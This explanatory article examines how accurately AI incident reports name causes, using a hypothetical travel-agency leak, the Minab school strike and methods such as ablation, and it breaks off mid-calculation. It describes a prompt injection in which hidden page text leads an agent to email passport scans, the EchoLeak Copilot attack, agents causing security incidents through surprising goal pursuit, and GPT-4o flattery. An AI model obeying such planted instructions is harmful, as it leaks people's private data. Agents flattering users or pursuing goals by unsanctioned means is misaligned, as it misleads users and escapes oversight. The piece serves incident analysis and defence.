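# How accurately public AI incident reports identify root causes

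## What it means for a report to name the cause of an AI failure

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or came close to it, though official definitions differ on whether near misses count. For example, a car on driver assistance might brake hard on an empty motorway, or an agent (an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account) might send a file to the wrong person. Soon afterwards, somebody publishes an explanation, such as that the model misread an instruction, an engineer changed a setting, or a user ignored a warning. Developers then repair whatever the explanation identifies as the cause, regulators question whoever it implicates, and researchers add it to their counts.

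It is hard to establish how often these explanations are right, because some of the people who write them have much more access to evidence than others, and they use the word "cause" to mean several things.

### Who writes the reports

Journalists usually publish first. They work from what outsiders can get, such as interviews with the people affected, screenshots, court filings and the company's statement, and seldom see a system's internal records.

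Database entries depend heavily on that journalism. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public catalogue whose editors write up incidents from media reports, legal allegations and other public disclosures. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, count more than 750 incidents in it, backed by over 3,000 reports, and say that editors frequently work without key facts. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) collects and labels news stories automatically. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that neither catalogue holds activity logs, system details or information about the tools an agent used. Editors can check articles against each other, but rarely against the system itself.

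A postmortem is an organisation's own published account of what failed and why. The organisation has the logs, the change history and the system itself, so it can test an explanation before publishing it. But usually nobody outside checks the work, and Ezell and colleagues note that companies have poor incentives to share some of what they find. Insiders also don't always know the cause. Paeth and colleagues observe that customers may have modified the system, the logs may cover too little, or someone may have destroyed them.

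Official investigations come from accident boards, regulators and commissions of inquiry, many of which can demand records. Such investigations have a long tradition in aviation but very little in AI so far. Ezell and colleagues worry that regulators may lack the skill to interpret the records they obtain. The EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under the European Commission's approach, providers at first give only the "likely cause" and leave the definitive root cause to a final report. It seems sensible to read any early explanation as a likely cause rather than a definitive one.

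### What happened, why it happened, and who is to blame

In a hypothetical case, a travel agency gives its staff an AI agent that can browse the web, open customer files and send email. An employee asks it to compare three hotels. One hotel's page contains an instruction for any AI system to email customer files to an outside address. The instruction is in white text on a white background, so human readers can't see it. The agent reads the page and starts sending passport scans to a stranger. Security researchers call this kind of attack a prompt injection.

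Investigators can establish the sequence of events in a failure from good logs. To explain why it happened, they have to claim that certain conditions made the difference, which involves some view of how things would have gone without them. Assigning blame requires a separate standard of what each person ought to have done.

The answers can easily differ. Whoever planted the text deserves most of the blame for the leak, but knowing that an attacker did it gives the agency almost no help in preventing the next one. The leak would not have happened without the employee's request, but the employee is not to blame for it. In *Human error*, a short paper for doctors, the accident psychologist Reason (2000) cites a judgement that about 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance were blameless. He also explains that causal accounts include blame anyway because blaming an individual is emotionally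 satisfying and because it suits managers to separate a person's unsafe act from the institution around it.

In some incidents, the AI system did not malfunction. The AIID includes deepfakes made for malicious purposes, where the software did what its user wanted. In those cases, an investigator can establish what happened and who is to blame, but will find no technical failure.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures on the blog *Surfing Complexity*, thinks the slide begins with the question "what went wrong?", because asking it presumes that a bad outcome must come from a bad action. In *What if everybody did everything right?*, Hochstein (2024) proposes asking instead how the incident could have happened if everyone made the best decision available, given what they knew and the pressures on them. This question works rather well for the travel agency, where the employee could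 not see the text and the engineer added email because staff kept asking for it.

Investigators can often reconstruct a person's reasons by imagining themselves in the same position, but this method is unreliable for an AI agent. Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) discusses security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which resulted from the surprising behaviour of AI agents. Hochstein interprets this behaviour less as a mistake than as the agents pursuing their goals by means no reasonable colleague would use. Explaining why an agent acted as it did therefore requires separate evidence.

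### But-for causes, contributing factors and root causes

A but-for cause is a condition without which the harm would not have occurred. Without the hidden text, the agent would have compared three hotels and stopped, so the text is a but-for cause of the leak. The agent's ability to email strangers, the employee's request and the office's electricity supply that morning are but-for causes too, so an investigator can't use the test alone to decide which causes to report. The test also requires working out what would have happened under different conditions, and Paeth and colleagues accept that the answer may be unattainable. Finally, the test misses causes that duplicate each other. If two of the hotel pages had carried the same hidden order, removing only one would not have prevented the leak, so neither would count as a but-for cause.

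A contributing factor makes the harm more likely or worse, whether or not the harm would have happened without it. Suppose the employee went to lunch while the agent worked, so the agent sent forty files instead of three before anyone noticed. The leak would have happened anyway, but the employee's absence made it larger.

A root cause is an underlying condition whose removal would prevent the failure from recurring, and a failure may have several. The unrestricted email permission is a much better candidate than the hidden text. The hidden text passes the but-for test, but if it were removed, another page with hidden instructions would cause the same failure.

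In everyday English "caused by" covers all of these, but some official forms are more careful. The OECD's proposed reporting framework, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, separates a direct cause from a contributing factor. *The problem with root cause analysis*, a paper on healthcare, describes root cause analysis as a range of approaches and tools drawn from several fields, so a company that announces one has told its readers little about what it did.

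### Five levels, five repairs

The leak has causes at five levels, each with a different remedy. The harness, in the second row, is the surrounding software that manages a model's instructions, memory, tools and permissions.

| Level | Cause of the leak | Remedy it points to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | It follows orders in a web page as if they came from the user | Train it to rank instructions by their source |
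| Harness | It passes page text to the model unfiltered and never checks outgoing mail | Filter what comes in and screen what goes out |
| Deployment | The agency connected one agent to customer files, the open web and unrestricted email | Cut the agent's access to what the task needs |
| User | The employee left the agent running unattended | Require a person's approval before each message |
| Organisation | Managers set a launch date that left no time to test for such attacks | Make a security test a condition of launch |

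Every row is true, and a reporter could honestly base a headline on any of them. Choosing one as the cause is called causal selection, and it determines who has to make the repair. If the agency's postmortem stops at the first row, the repair falls to the company that trained the model. That company, writing its own account, may find the third row a more natural choice.

Ezell and colleagues use a nearly identical example but sort the causes a little differently, into three groups. System factors include training, system prompts and the harness, which they call scaffolding. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information an agent encounters. Cognitive errors are observable flaws in how the agent took in information, understood it, made decisions or acted, though they say the label doesn't imply a human-like mind. These errors are closest to the harm and result from the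 other two groups, so an account that ends with "the agent misunderstood" leaves out what caused the misunderstanding. The three groups don't include the organisation itself, whereas aviation's classification scheme, HFACS, covers unsafe acts, their preconditions, poor supervision and organisational influences.

### The case against a single root cause

Many accident researchers would object to the phrase "the root cause" because it implies that an accident has only one. The best-known explanation is James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which a hazardous system has several layers of defence, each with holes, and harm gets through only when the holes happen to line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which designers and managers create and which can lie dormant for years. Reason argued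 that nearly all adverse events combine the two.

Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, argues that investigators construct causes rather than find them. In his account, an accident happens only when several factors combine, each of them necessary, and a "root cause" is the point where someone stopped looking. His main example is the crash of American Airlines flight 965 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. Colombia's aviation authority, which employed the air traffic controller, found that the controller played no part and that the pilots had misused the cockpit automation, lost track of the terrain and hurried their approach. The airline cited the controller's language and inattention, a poor navigation database and missing radar coverage. Dekker concludes that each was right about the factors it named but wrong to leave out the rest.

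That argument is persuasive about the factors each side listed, but less so about the authority's denial. The controller's conduct either made a difference or did not, so the two reports cannot both be right about it.

Hochstein argues in *The problem with a root cause is that it explains too much* (Surfing Complexity, 2024) that a weakness investigators label a root cause was usually also present when nothing failed. The travel agency's agent might have had the same email permission for months and read thousands of pages without leaking anything. If the permission were enough to cause a leak, there would have been one every day. Calling it the root cause leaves out whatever kept the system safe the rest of the time.

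Nancy Leveson of MIT developed an accident-analysis method called CAST. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* also warn of a practical problem, "root cause seduction", in which assuming that there is a root cause gives an illusion of control. Investigators settle on operator error or a technical fault and fix the symptom, and then the same accident happens again. *The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) uses complexity theory to make the point, arguing that performance emerges from interactions while people still tend to blame components.

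In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company wrote, in a passage that Ezell and colleagues quote, that changes which had looked beneficial individually "may have played a part in tipping the scales ...". If that is correct, there was no single bad change for an investigation to find.

Even when an accident has no single cause, somebody still has to decide what to fix first. A commission under Judge Moshansky investigated the 1989 Air Ontario crash at Dryden, Canada, and issued 191 recommendations but declined to name any probable cause. That is probably more accurate, but it leaves someone else to rank the problems. Hochstein accepts that no team can find and patch every weakness, so he would ask whether repairing a particular one is worth the delay to other work. Where the rules demand a probable cause, Dekker advises giving the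 shortest possible summary of the whole sequence of events, starting as far back as the investigator can.

Some critics think the search for distant causes has gone too far. *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* (2021) argues from a series of case studies that enthusiasm for finding latent conditions has created the illusion that management is responsible for every error, and that the actions of front-line workers sometimes matter more than is now usually acknowledged. The paper grants that management may very often be responsible in major accidents. Its warning still seems fair for AI, because so many launches are rushed that haste rarely explains why one failed and another did not.

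Although an AI failure has no single root cause, a published explanation can still be wrong about what caused it. Whether a condition was present and whether removing it would have changed the outcome are questions of fact, even when nobody can answer them.

### Grading a stated cause

Four grades cover the ways a stated cause can fare against the evidence. The examples imagine different explanations of the travel agency's leak.

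| Grade | Test | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed | Evidence beyond the author's word shows that the condition was present and made the difference, and the account omits nothing of similar weight | "Hidden text triggered the leak through an unrestricted email tool": in replays, removing either one stops it |
| Incomplete | The condition was present and important, but the account omits another that mattered as much | "A malicious web page caused the leak", with no mention of the email tool |
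| Wrong | The condition was absent, made no difference, or was minor beside one the account omits | "An employee opened a phishing email": the logs show no such email |
| Unresolved | The available evidence cannot decide between the stated cause and a rival | "The model mistook the page's text for the user's request": no record of its reasoning survives |

Deciding whether an account is incomplete or wrong takes some judgement. Attributing the leak to the employee's lunch break would be wrong, even though the break happened, because the leak would have started anyway.

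An explanation isn't confirmed just because nothing contradicts it. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company attributed this to a modification of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The explanation is plausible and fits the behaviour, but it is still unresolved because only the company's statement supports it. OpenAI's explanation, which the company itself worded tentatively as "may have played a part", is also unresolved.

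Each claim gets its own grade, so one report can receive several. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers demonstrated the attack and Microsoft fixed the flaw, so there is little doubt that the hidden instructions triggered the failure. But Ezell and colleagues, working from the public advisories, could not tell whether Copilot failed to distinguish the malicious commands from a trusted user's, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These two failures probably need different fixes, and determining which one occurred would require logs and reasoning records that Microsoft had not made public.

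## Tracing a stated cause back to its first source

Most readers get the explanation of an AI failure at least third hand. For example, an official talks to a newspaper, a website summarises the newspaper's article, and a newsletter summarises the website. By the time an editor adds the case to a database, thirty articles may give the same cause, and all of them could be based on the official's one conversation with the newspaper.

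To trace a stated cause, a researcher first follows links and credits back to someone who isn't repeating anyone else, then checks by date that nobody made the claim earlier. The researcher then finds out who that person was and what they could see. Someone who read the system's logs, someone who heard a briefing about them and someone who studied satellite photographs might all name the same cause, with very different authority. Next, the researcher reads the retellings from earliest to latest and copies out the causal sentence from each, since the important changes are often only a word or two long, such as the loss of "reportedly" or "may have". The last step is to check whether anyone updated the pages that carried the early version when better evidence arrived.

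A story usually contains several claims, and each has to be traced separately. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a research group that documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. US forces were using Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, which used Anthropic's language model, Claude. Within three weeks, people had publicly blamed Iran, AI, an old database and careless human analysts.

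### Who fired the missiles

By 2 March some people were claiming that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had hit the school. A journalist who works with open-source material rejected that claim in New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026). Two days later, satellite photographs in NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) suggested a precision attack on the military complex next door.

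The news agency AP (2026) added circumstantial evidence on 6 March. The US had acknowledged strikes in the province and had an aircraft carrier within range, whereas Israel had reported no strikes south of Isfahan, 500 miles away. On 7 March President Trump told reporters that Iran had done it. The next day Iran's semi-official Mehr agency posted a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school. Reuters confirmed the location by matching buildings, trees, utility poles, and the layout of the wall and road against satellite images (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Pentagon elevates investigation into Iran school strike*). The US is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks.

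Meanwhile, officials were confirming the same thing in private. Reuters reported on 5 March that an internal military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible, according to its later article *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). On 11 March The New York Times (2026) published the preliminary finding of US responsibility in much more detail. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) cites one official for the finding, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two.

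Reporters were fairly open about the gaps. TIME (2026) could not verify where Iranian state media had collected the missile fragments it displayed. AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) explained that the agency could not reach the site. The video shows a missile hitting the base, not the school. The journalism was still good, because several kinds of evidence that outsiders could check all contradicted the president's denial, and the anonymous officials were confirming what was already visible. By June, Trump was saying that mistakes are made in war.

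### Why the school was a target

Early explanations of the mistake were weaker because photographs could not show its cause. On 4 March, NPR, an outside observer, suggested that outdated targeting information might be to blame. The building had once belonged to the base, and a wall was built between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, so a target list older than the wall would show one military site. NPR presented this explanation as a guess, and it has held up rather well.

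The New York Times gave it proper support a week later, citing people briefed on the investigation. They said that officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had created the coordinates from outdated data, supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), that still labelled the school a military target. They called the findings preliminary and did not know why nobody had double-checked the data.

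The suspicion of AI grew from reports that the US was using AI in the war. On 3 March, *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) repeated a Wall Street Journal report that the military had used Claude in its attack. By 6 March a local news outlet, This Week in Worcester, was reporting that Pentagon investigators were looking at whether an AI program had flagged the school from archived intelligence, according to *Pentagon Investigates Whether AI Targeting Error Led to Iran School Bombing*, a summary by the aggregator AI Productivity. A week later The Independent, a national newspaper, raised the idea as a question in its headline, *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). Showing that Claude picked this school would require evidence about this particular target, which a report that the military used Claude in the campaign doesn't supply.

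The New York Times did ask about AI. Investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-crunching programs caused the error. Officials said new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and they thought a common human mistake was more likely.

On 18 March, Albergotti (2026) concluded in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the early speculation about AI had been wrong. Former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign blamed the thousands of people who study satellite photographs and build target lists ahead of possible wars. But much of the article describes how the US normally picks targets. The compound "would have been" a target chosen well in advance, human reviewers would have looked it over in the last day or two before the strike, and it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a computer comparison of old and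 new images. These are informed inferences from usual practice, and the people who made them may not have seen the records of this strike.

Anonymous sources are often the only people with access, so their accounts are worth weighing by how close they were to the evidence, why they wanted anonymity, and whom their account protects. The officials who spoke to the New York Times asked for anonymity because the investigation was sensitive and they were contradicting the president. They had little apparent reason to invent US responsibility. Their remark about AI deserves less weight because it carried little risk for them, the military had an interest in defending tools it was using that same week, and outsiders could not check the remark against a photograph. We also can't tell how much the different outlets' sources overlap, so four stories citing officials may not mean four separate groups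 of officials.

In late June Bloomberg reported what investigators had learned about the old data. In 2019 an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that this database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and that its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its record. An optional procedure called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target, might have caught the error, but it is unclear whether anyone started it.

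Albergotti had written that officials failed to recognise subtle changes in the images, but at least one analyst did recognise them, and the information got no further. Training analysts to look harder would do little to fix that problem, while connecting the two systems might have prevented the strike.

The fullest account came on 20 September, again from Bloomberg, which cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises it in a newsletter as three failures:

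- The intelligence was out of date.
- The Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by roughly 90%, leaving one person at Central Command, and none of these specialists reviewed the site before the strike.
- Personnel relied too much on AI under time pressure. Maven condensed hours of building and vetting target lists into minutes, and some staff reportedly expected it to flag stale intelligence. It didn't.

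Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

The claim that AI had nothing to do with the strike has not held up very well either. The September account describes people relying on software for a check it did not make, not a model mistaking a school for a barracks.

Nobody outside the government can compare these leaks with the report. Three sources in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) said in July that leaders had held off on ordering a standard intelligence review, which raises some doubt about how thorough the inquiry was. An official quoted in Egypt Independent's copy of that story gave a less damning explanation for the delay, saying that the failures went back years and involved several layers. Crust News' *Hegseth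 Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg story that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would stay unpublished until at least after the midterm elections of 3 November. On 26 November, O'Connor (2026) wrote in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had yet to release its findings.

On the four-grade scale, "outdated target data" looks incomplete rather than wrong. Satellite images and several rounds of official sources support it, but it doesn't mention that checks were missing. The claim that AI contributed is unresolved.

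### How the claims changed in retelling

Within days, outlets were crediting the story of the analyst's note to different sources. Shafirko (2026), in *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране*, credited Bloomberg on 27 June. The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times but mentions that Bloomberg had contacted the DIA. InoSMI, a Russian site that translates foreign journalism, attributes its version, *Обо всем знали* (2026), to The Wall Street Journal but names Bloomberg in the summary below the headline. Newspapers often reprint agency stories, and that is probably what happened here. A reader who counted the credited outlets would mistake what was most likely one investigation for three.

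InoSMI's headline also changed the meaning. The Russian translates roughly as "They knew about everything", followed by a statement that someone warned the Pentagon before the strike that its data was inaccurate. This implies that commanders ignored a warning, but in the story the analyst's note never reached them, and those failures need different fixes.

With the September report, a headline presented a contributing factor as the cause. Erfan's text keeps Bloomberg's wording, in which several failures "contributed to" the strike and overreliance on AI comes last, but the headline above it is "Pentagon Blames AI". The Pentagon had published nothing at that point, and its spokesperson had declined to comment except to say that the investigation was continuing. By contrast, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) listed outdated intelligence, late satellite images and excessive trust in AI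 together, under a headline about a chain of errors.

In India, Mathrubhumi's *മിനാബ് സ്‌കൂളിലെ കൂട്ടക്കൊല* (2026) presents Maven as what went wrong in its Malayalam headline and refers to "AI targeting errors" in its English description. Trusting a machine too much is a human error, whereas a targeting error by AI would be a software fault. This difference of two or three words shifts responsibility for the repair from the military to Palantir.

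Some retellings add to a claim. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) calls AI's role in the Minab strike unclear, but in the next sentence attributes to Central Command a preliminary assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Klare then quotes the New York Times account of the preliminary findings, but that account contains no such list, with the school's military label coming from the DIA. Klare may have had another source for the detail but doesn't name one.

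Small details also change as a story is retold. Crust News places Trump's accusation against Iran after the footage of the Tomahawk appeared, but according to the New York Times, Trump spoke on the Saturday and Mehr posted the video on the Sunday. The order matters a little for judging what Trump was ignoring, although he kept suggesting other culprits after the video came out.

An early death toll can stay in use after a better one is available. Iranian officials said in March that at least 175 people had died. By early July Airwars had identified 157 of the dead by name and put the total between 157 and 168, according to an AP passage reproduced in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. On 13 July Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) still wrote of at least 175 in their letter demanding the full investigation. A correction to a causal claim will probably take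 longer to be adopted, because it is harder to state and easier to dispute than a count.

### Two database entries for one strike

Both main public catalogues have a page on Minab. The OECD's monitor, AIM, has *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, and the AI Incident Database (AIID) has *Incident 1492*.

| | AIM page, as of 19 March 2026 | AIID entry 1492 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause in the text | A US military AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused a fatal targeting error | The school may have been mistaken for a military site, with possible reliance on outdated target data |
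| Cause or severity in the labels | "AI hazard", meaning no harm has yet occurred | Main cause: "AI"; type of risk: lack of capability or robustness |
| Author of the text | Software | A human editor |
| Author of the labels | Software | Software |
| Articles listed | Six, mostly about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon | Two, from the Washington Post and the Guardian |

AIM's summary misplaces the word "reportedly," applying it only to the name of the system and stating as fact that AI caused the error. The label also contradicts the summary, since a strike that killed at least 157 people can't be an event without harm. The same page lists death as the type of harm.

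According to AIM's notes on the six articles on the page, only one, a piece by D. Belli and P. Nemitz in the Italian outlet TPI, attributed the deaths to an AI error in targeting. The explanation for the "hazard" label matches word for word the note on a different article, which covered Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon and reported no harm from AI. The software seems to have built its summary from one article and its label from another. All six articles date from 18 or 19 March. The New York Times had reported officials' doubts about a technological cause a week earlier, but the page did not mention them.

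The text of the AIID entry is much more careful. Its title describes a "purportedly" AI-enabled system that was "reportedly" implicated, and the description says only that Maven was part of the campaign's targeting workflow. But software filled in the entry's classification, and it entered "AI" in the field for what, if anything, the sources present as the main cause of the risk. One of the entry's two sources is a Guardian essay whose headline begins "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing" and goes on to say that the truth is more worrying. A researcher who downloads the database and counts that field will add Minab to the failures caused by AI, even though the entry's text would leave a reader with about the right amount of doubt.

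### Whether AI made the mistake more likely

There is a reasonable case that AI mattered at Minab even if no model misidentified anything. According to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which Central Command's leader described as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators get very little time to review each target at this pace. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties had often come from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies existing tasks can speed up that error. CNN (2026) reported in May that Democrats in Congress had asked whether automation bias, which means trusting a machine's suggestion without enough scepticism,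 played a part. Albergotti, who blames humans for the strike, also accepts that automation raises the number of strikes and could produce deadly errors at scale.

The argument about the number of strikes should be separated from the argument about speed, because the two would need different evidence. If the military makes the same proportion of mistakes but strikes twice as many places, it will make twice as many mistakes. To show that this explains the Minab strike, someone would have to show that a smaller campaign would have left the compound off the target list. That seems doubtful, since Trump had made Iran's navy a priority and the target was a naval base.

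Speed is the more plausible route. By 2018, according to Erfan's summary, commercial satellite images already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. A reviewer with a recent photograph and an hour to study it might well have noticed them. But staff had reviewed the building several times before the war without correcting its record, so slower review had already failed. The US has also made this kind of mistake without any such software. In 1999 its forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA supplied targeting data based on outdated maps. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan, one in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed 10 civilians.

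After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This is weak evidence that Maven caused the error, because companies often improve a product after an accident whether or not the product caused it. The change shows that Palantir thought such a check was feasible, but not that the check would have caught this error.

Sources also disagree about what Claude was doing. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Maven's records for the Minab compound would settle the question for that target by showing whether it came from the old database list or whether the software proposed it or moved it up the ranking.

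Time stamps would show how long reviewers spent on the file, which investigators could compare with the time spent on similar targets in earlier campaigns. Messages and orders from the days before the strike might show whether officers dropped the optional vetting to save time or because they believed Maven would catch old data. The most direct test would be to give the same target file to comparable reviewers, some with minutes and some with hours, some with Maven and some without, and count how many notice the school. If most of them miss it even with hours to review the file, the speed of the campaign made little difference and investigators should focus mainly on the database. If the slower groups usually catch it, AI-assisted targeting contributed to the error without Claude or Maven misidentifying anything.

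## Finding the evidence that could settle the cause

The Pentagon and Palantir hold the records that would settle the Minab question, and outsiders lack similar records for most AI failures. A reader can still work out which record would test a stated cause, whether the person who stated it had that record, and how much the record could prove.

### Which record tests which cause

Ezell and colleagues ask what information would test each of their three groups of causes: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

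The types of cognitive error follow the order in which an agent works. Ezell and colleagues imagine a coding agent adding card payments to a website. It might overlook existing code and plan a duplicate, or misunderstand what a subscription is and never write the part that bills customers each month. It might choose to build its own card form when the payment company offers a safer one. Or it might choose the right approach but leave out error handling.

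| Suspected cause | Records that would test it | What an outsider usually has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System factor | System prompt, harness logs, change logs, training documents, the software itself | A published system card, sometimes the system prompt |
| Contextual factor | The user's prompts, the pages and emails the agent read, the tools' versions, errors and state | The user's screenshots and the tools' public manuals |
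| Cognitive error | Reasoning traces, the agent's responses and actions, time stamps | The final answer or its visible effects |

The records in the last row also help identify the other two kinds of cause, but almost nothing else in the logs helps identify a cognitive error. "The agent misunderstood the request" is therefore one of the hardest explanations for an outsider to check, although it is one of the easiest to write.

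A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model generates while working towards an answer. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) explain that developers have reasons to withhold raw traces, because the traces sometimes contain dangerous information and competitors could train models on them. Still, in a pilot risk assessment, several developers gave raw traces from their internal models to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

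Investigators who want to rerun a failure need still more, including the exact model version, the settings that control randomness and the state of every tool at the time. Some of this evidence disappears quickly. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers arrange to have nothing stored. A lawsuit or newspaper investigation can easily start after those 30 days.

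Missing details also make different failures look alike. In an example from Paeth and colleagues, one self-driving car brakes suddenly on a highway and another of the same model misreads a stop sign. Public reports of such accidents often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart, so investigators end up treating them as a group.

### From assertion to replication

The kinds of evidence below are listed from weak to strong. The order is only a guide, since a complete log can be stronger evidence than a careless rerun.

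| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assertion: somebody names a cause | Almost nothing | Whether the condition existed at all |
| Matching dates: the failure began soon after a change | Changes made after the failure began | Everything else that changed around then |
| Logs: records show what was present and in what order | Conditions that were absent | Whether a condition made any difference |
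| Reproduction: the failure happens again in a rerun | An invented or misread report, and causes absent from the rerun | Which of the remaining conditions matters |
| Ablation: the failure stops when investigators reverse one condition and leave the rest | Explanations in which that condition made no difference | Other conditions that were also necessary |
| Independent replication: outsiders repeat the ablation | Mistakes and bias peculiar to the first team | Flaws that both teams' methods share |

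Dates are probably the most tempting kind of evidence to rely on. GPT-4o's flattery began with the April 2025 update, but we can't tell from the date which changes in the update caused it.

Investigators can use logs to rule out a cause more easily than to prove one. If the travel agency's records contain no phishing email, nobody opened one, but if they contain the hidden text, an investigator still has to show that it affected the outcome. Researchers who study agents often have a person or a language model read the transcript of a failed run and name what went wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a reader of transcripts can't separate a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. MAST, a well-known list of failure types, comes from 150 transcripts, and its creators acknowledged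 that failures to verify work also appear frequently in successful runs.

Counting transcripts doesn't settle the cause, because the counts can reflect how the tests were designed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 9,199 successful attacks on agents in a safety benchmark and found that 84.9% arrived through the responses of online services. But of the test tasks they could classify, 84.6% were designed to deliver attacks that way. After adjusting for the types of behaviour and attack, they could not tell whether service responses were more dangerous than local files.

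Language models have the same difficulty when they read the evidence. Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, uses Claude to investigate outages. Palcuie's *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026) rates Claude as superhuman at reading logs but finds that it still confuses correlation with causation when looking for a root cause.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose an ablation designed for agents. Investigators restore the agent to a point partway through the failed run, change one thing in the history it can read, and let it continue. At the travel agency, they would return to the moment after the agent opened the hotel's page, delete the hidden text, and see whether the agent still sent the passport scans. They could also replace the hidden text with harmless text of the same length, to check that its content mattered and not just its length. Or they could move the instruction into the employee's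 message, to see whether the agent treats the two sources differently.

The apparent source of a wrong claim can greatly affect whether a model corrects it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which Chen and colleagues took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. Models' rate of explicit correction rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

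Some teams already build this kind of test into routine work. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, describes replaying a confirmed failure, where feasible, while varying the model, the written instructions and the tools separately. If the replays can't isolate a cause, the system records several causes or "unknown". A system that attributed every failure to the model would train it to work around broken tools. Anthropic also reported ablations in April 2026.

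A rerun is useful only if it restores the original conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states of an environment in which tools fail at random. They restored a copy of each state that matched it byte for byte, then compared the copy's run with the original. The copies diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states when the tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when the tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the computer's stream of random numbers, and once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched.

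The copies of each state matched one another exactly, so a team that compared only its reruns would have noticed nothing. The experiment used a fixed script instead of a language model, and the final scores were the same every time. It therefore demonstrates a hazard in replay tools, but nobody yet knows how often that hazard leads investigators to the wrong cause.

### How much a rollback proves

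Companies often respond to a fault by undoing recent changes. If the fault stops, they may blame the most suspicious change. Readers can use Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation after new evidence, to judge how confident to be in that conclusion.

Suppose engineers suspect one change and give it a 30% chance of being responsible. They roll back several changes at once, and the failure stops. If the suspect is responsible, they would expect this result 90% of the time, allowing for a rollback that misses something. If the suspect is innocent, they would expect it 20% of the time, because the real cause may be among the other changes or the fault may have faded by itself. The new probability is:

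0.30 × 0.90 ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.27 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 66%

Now suppose they had reversed only the suspect and left everything else running. An innocent suspect would produce the same result only by coincidence, say 2% of the time:

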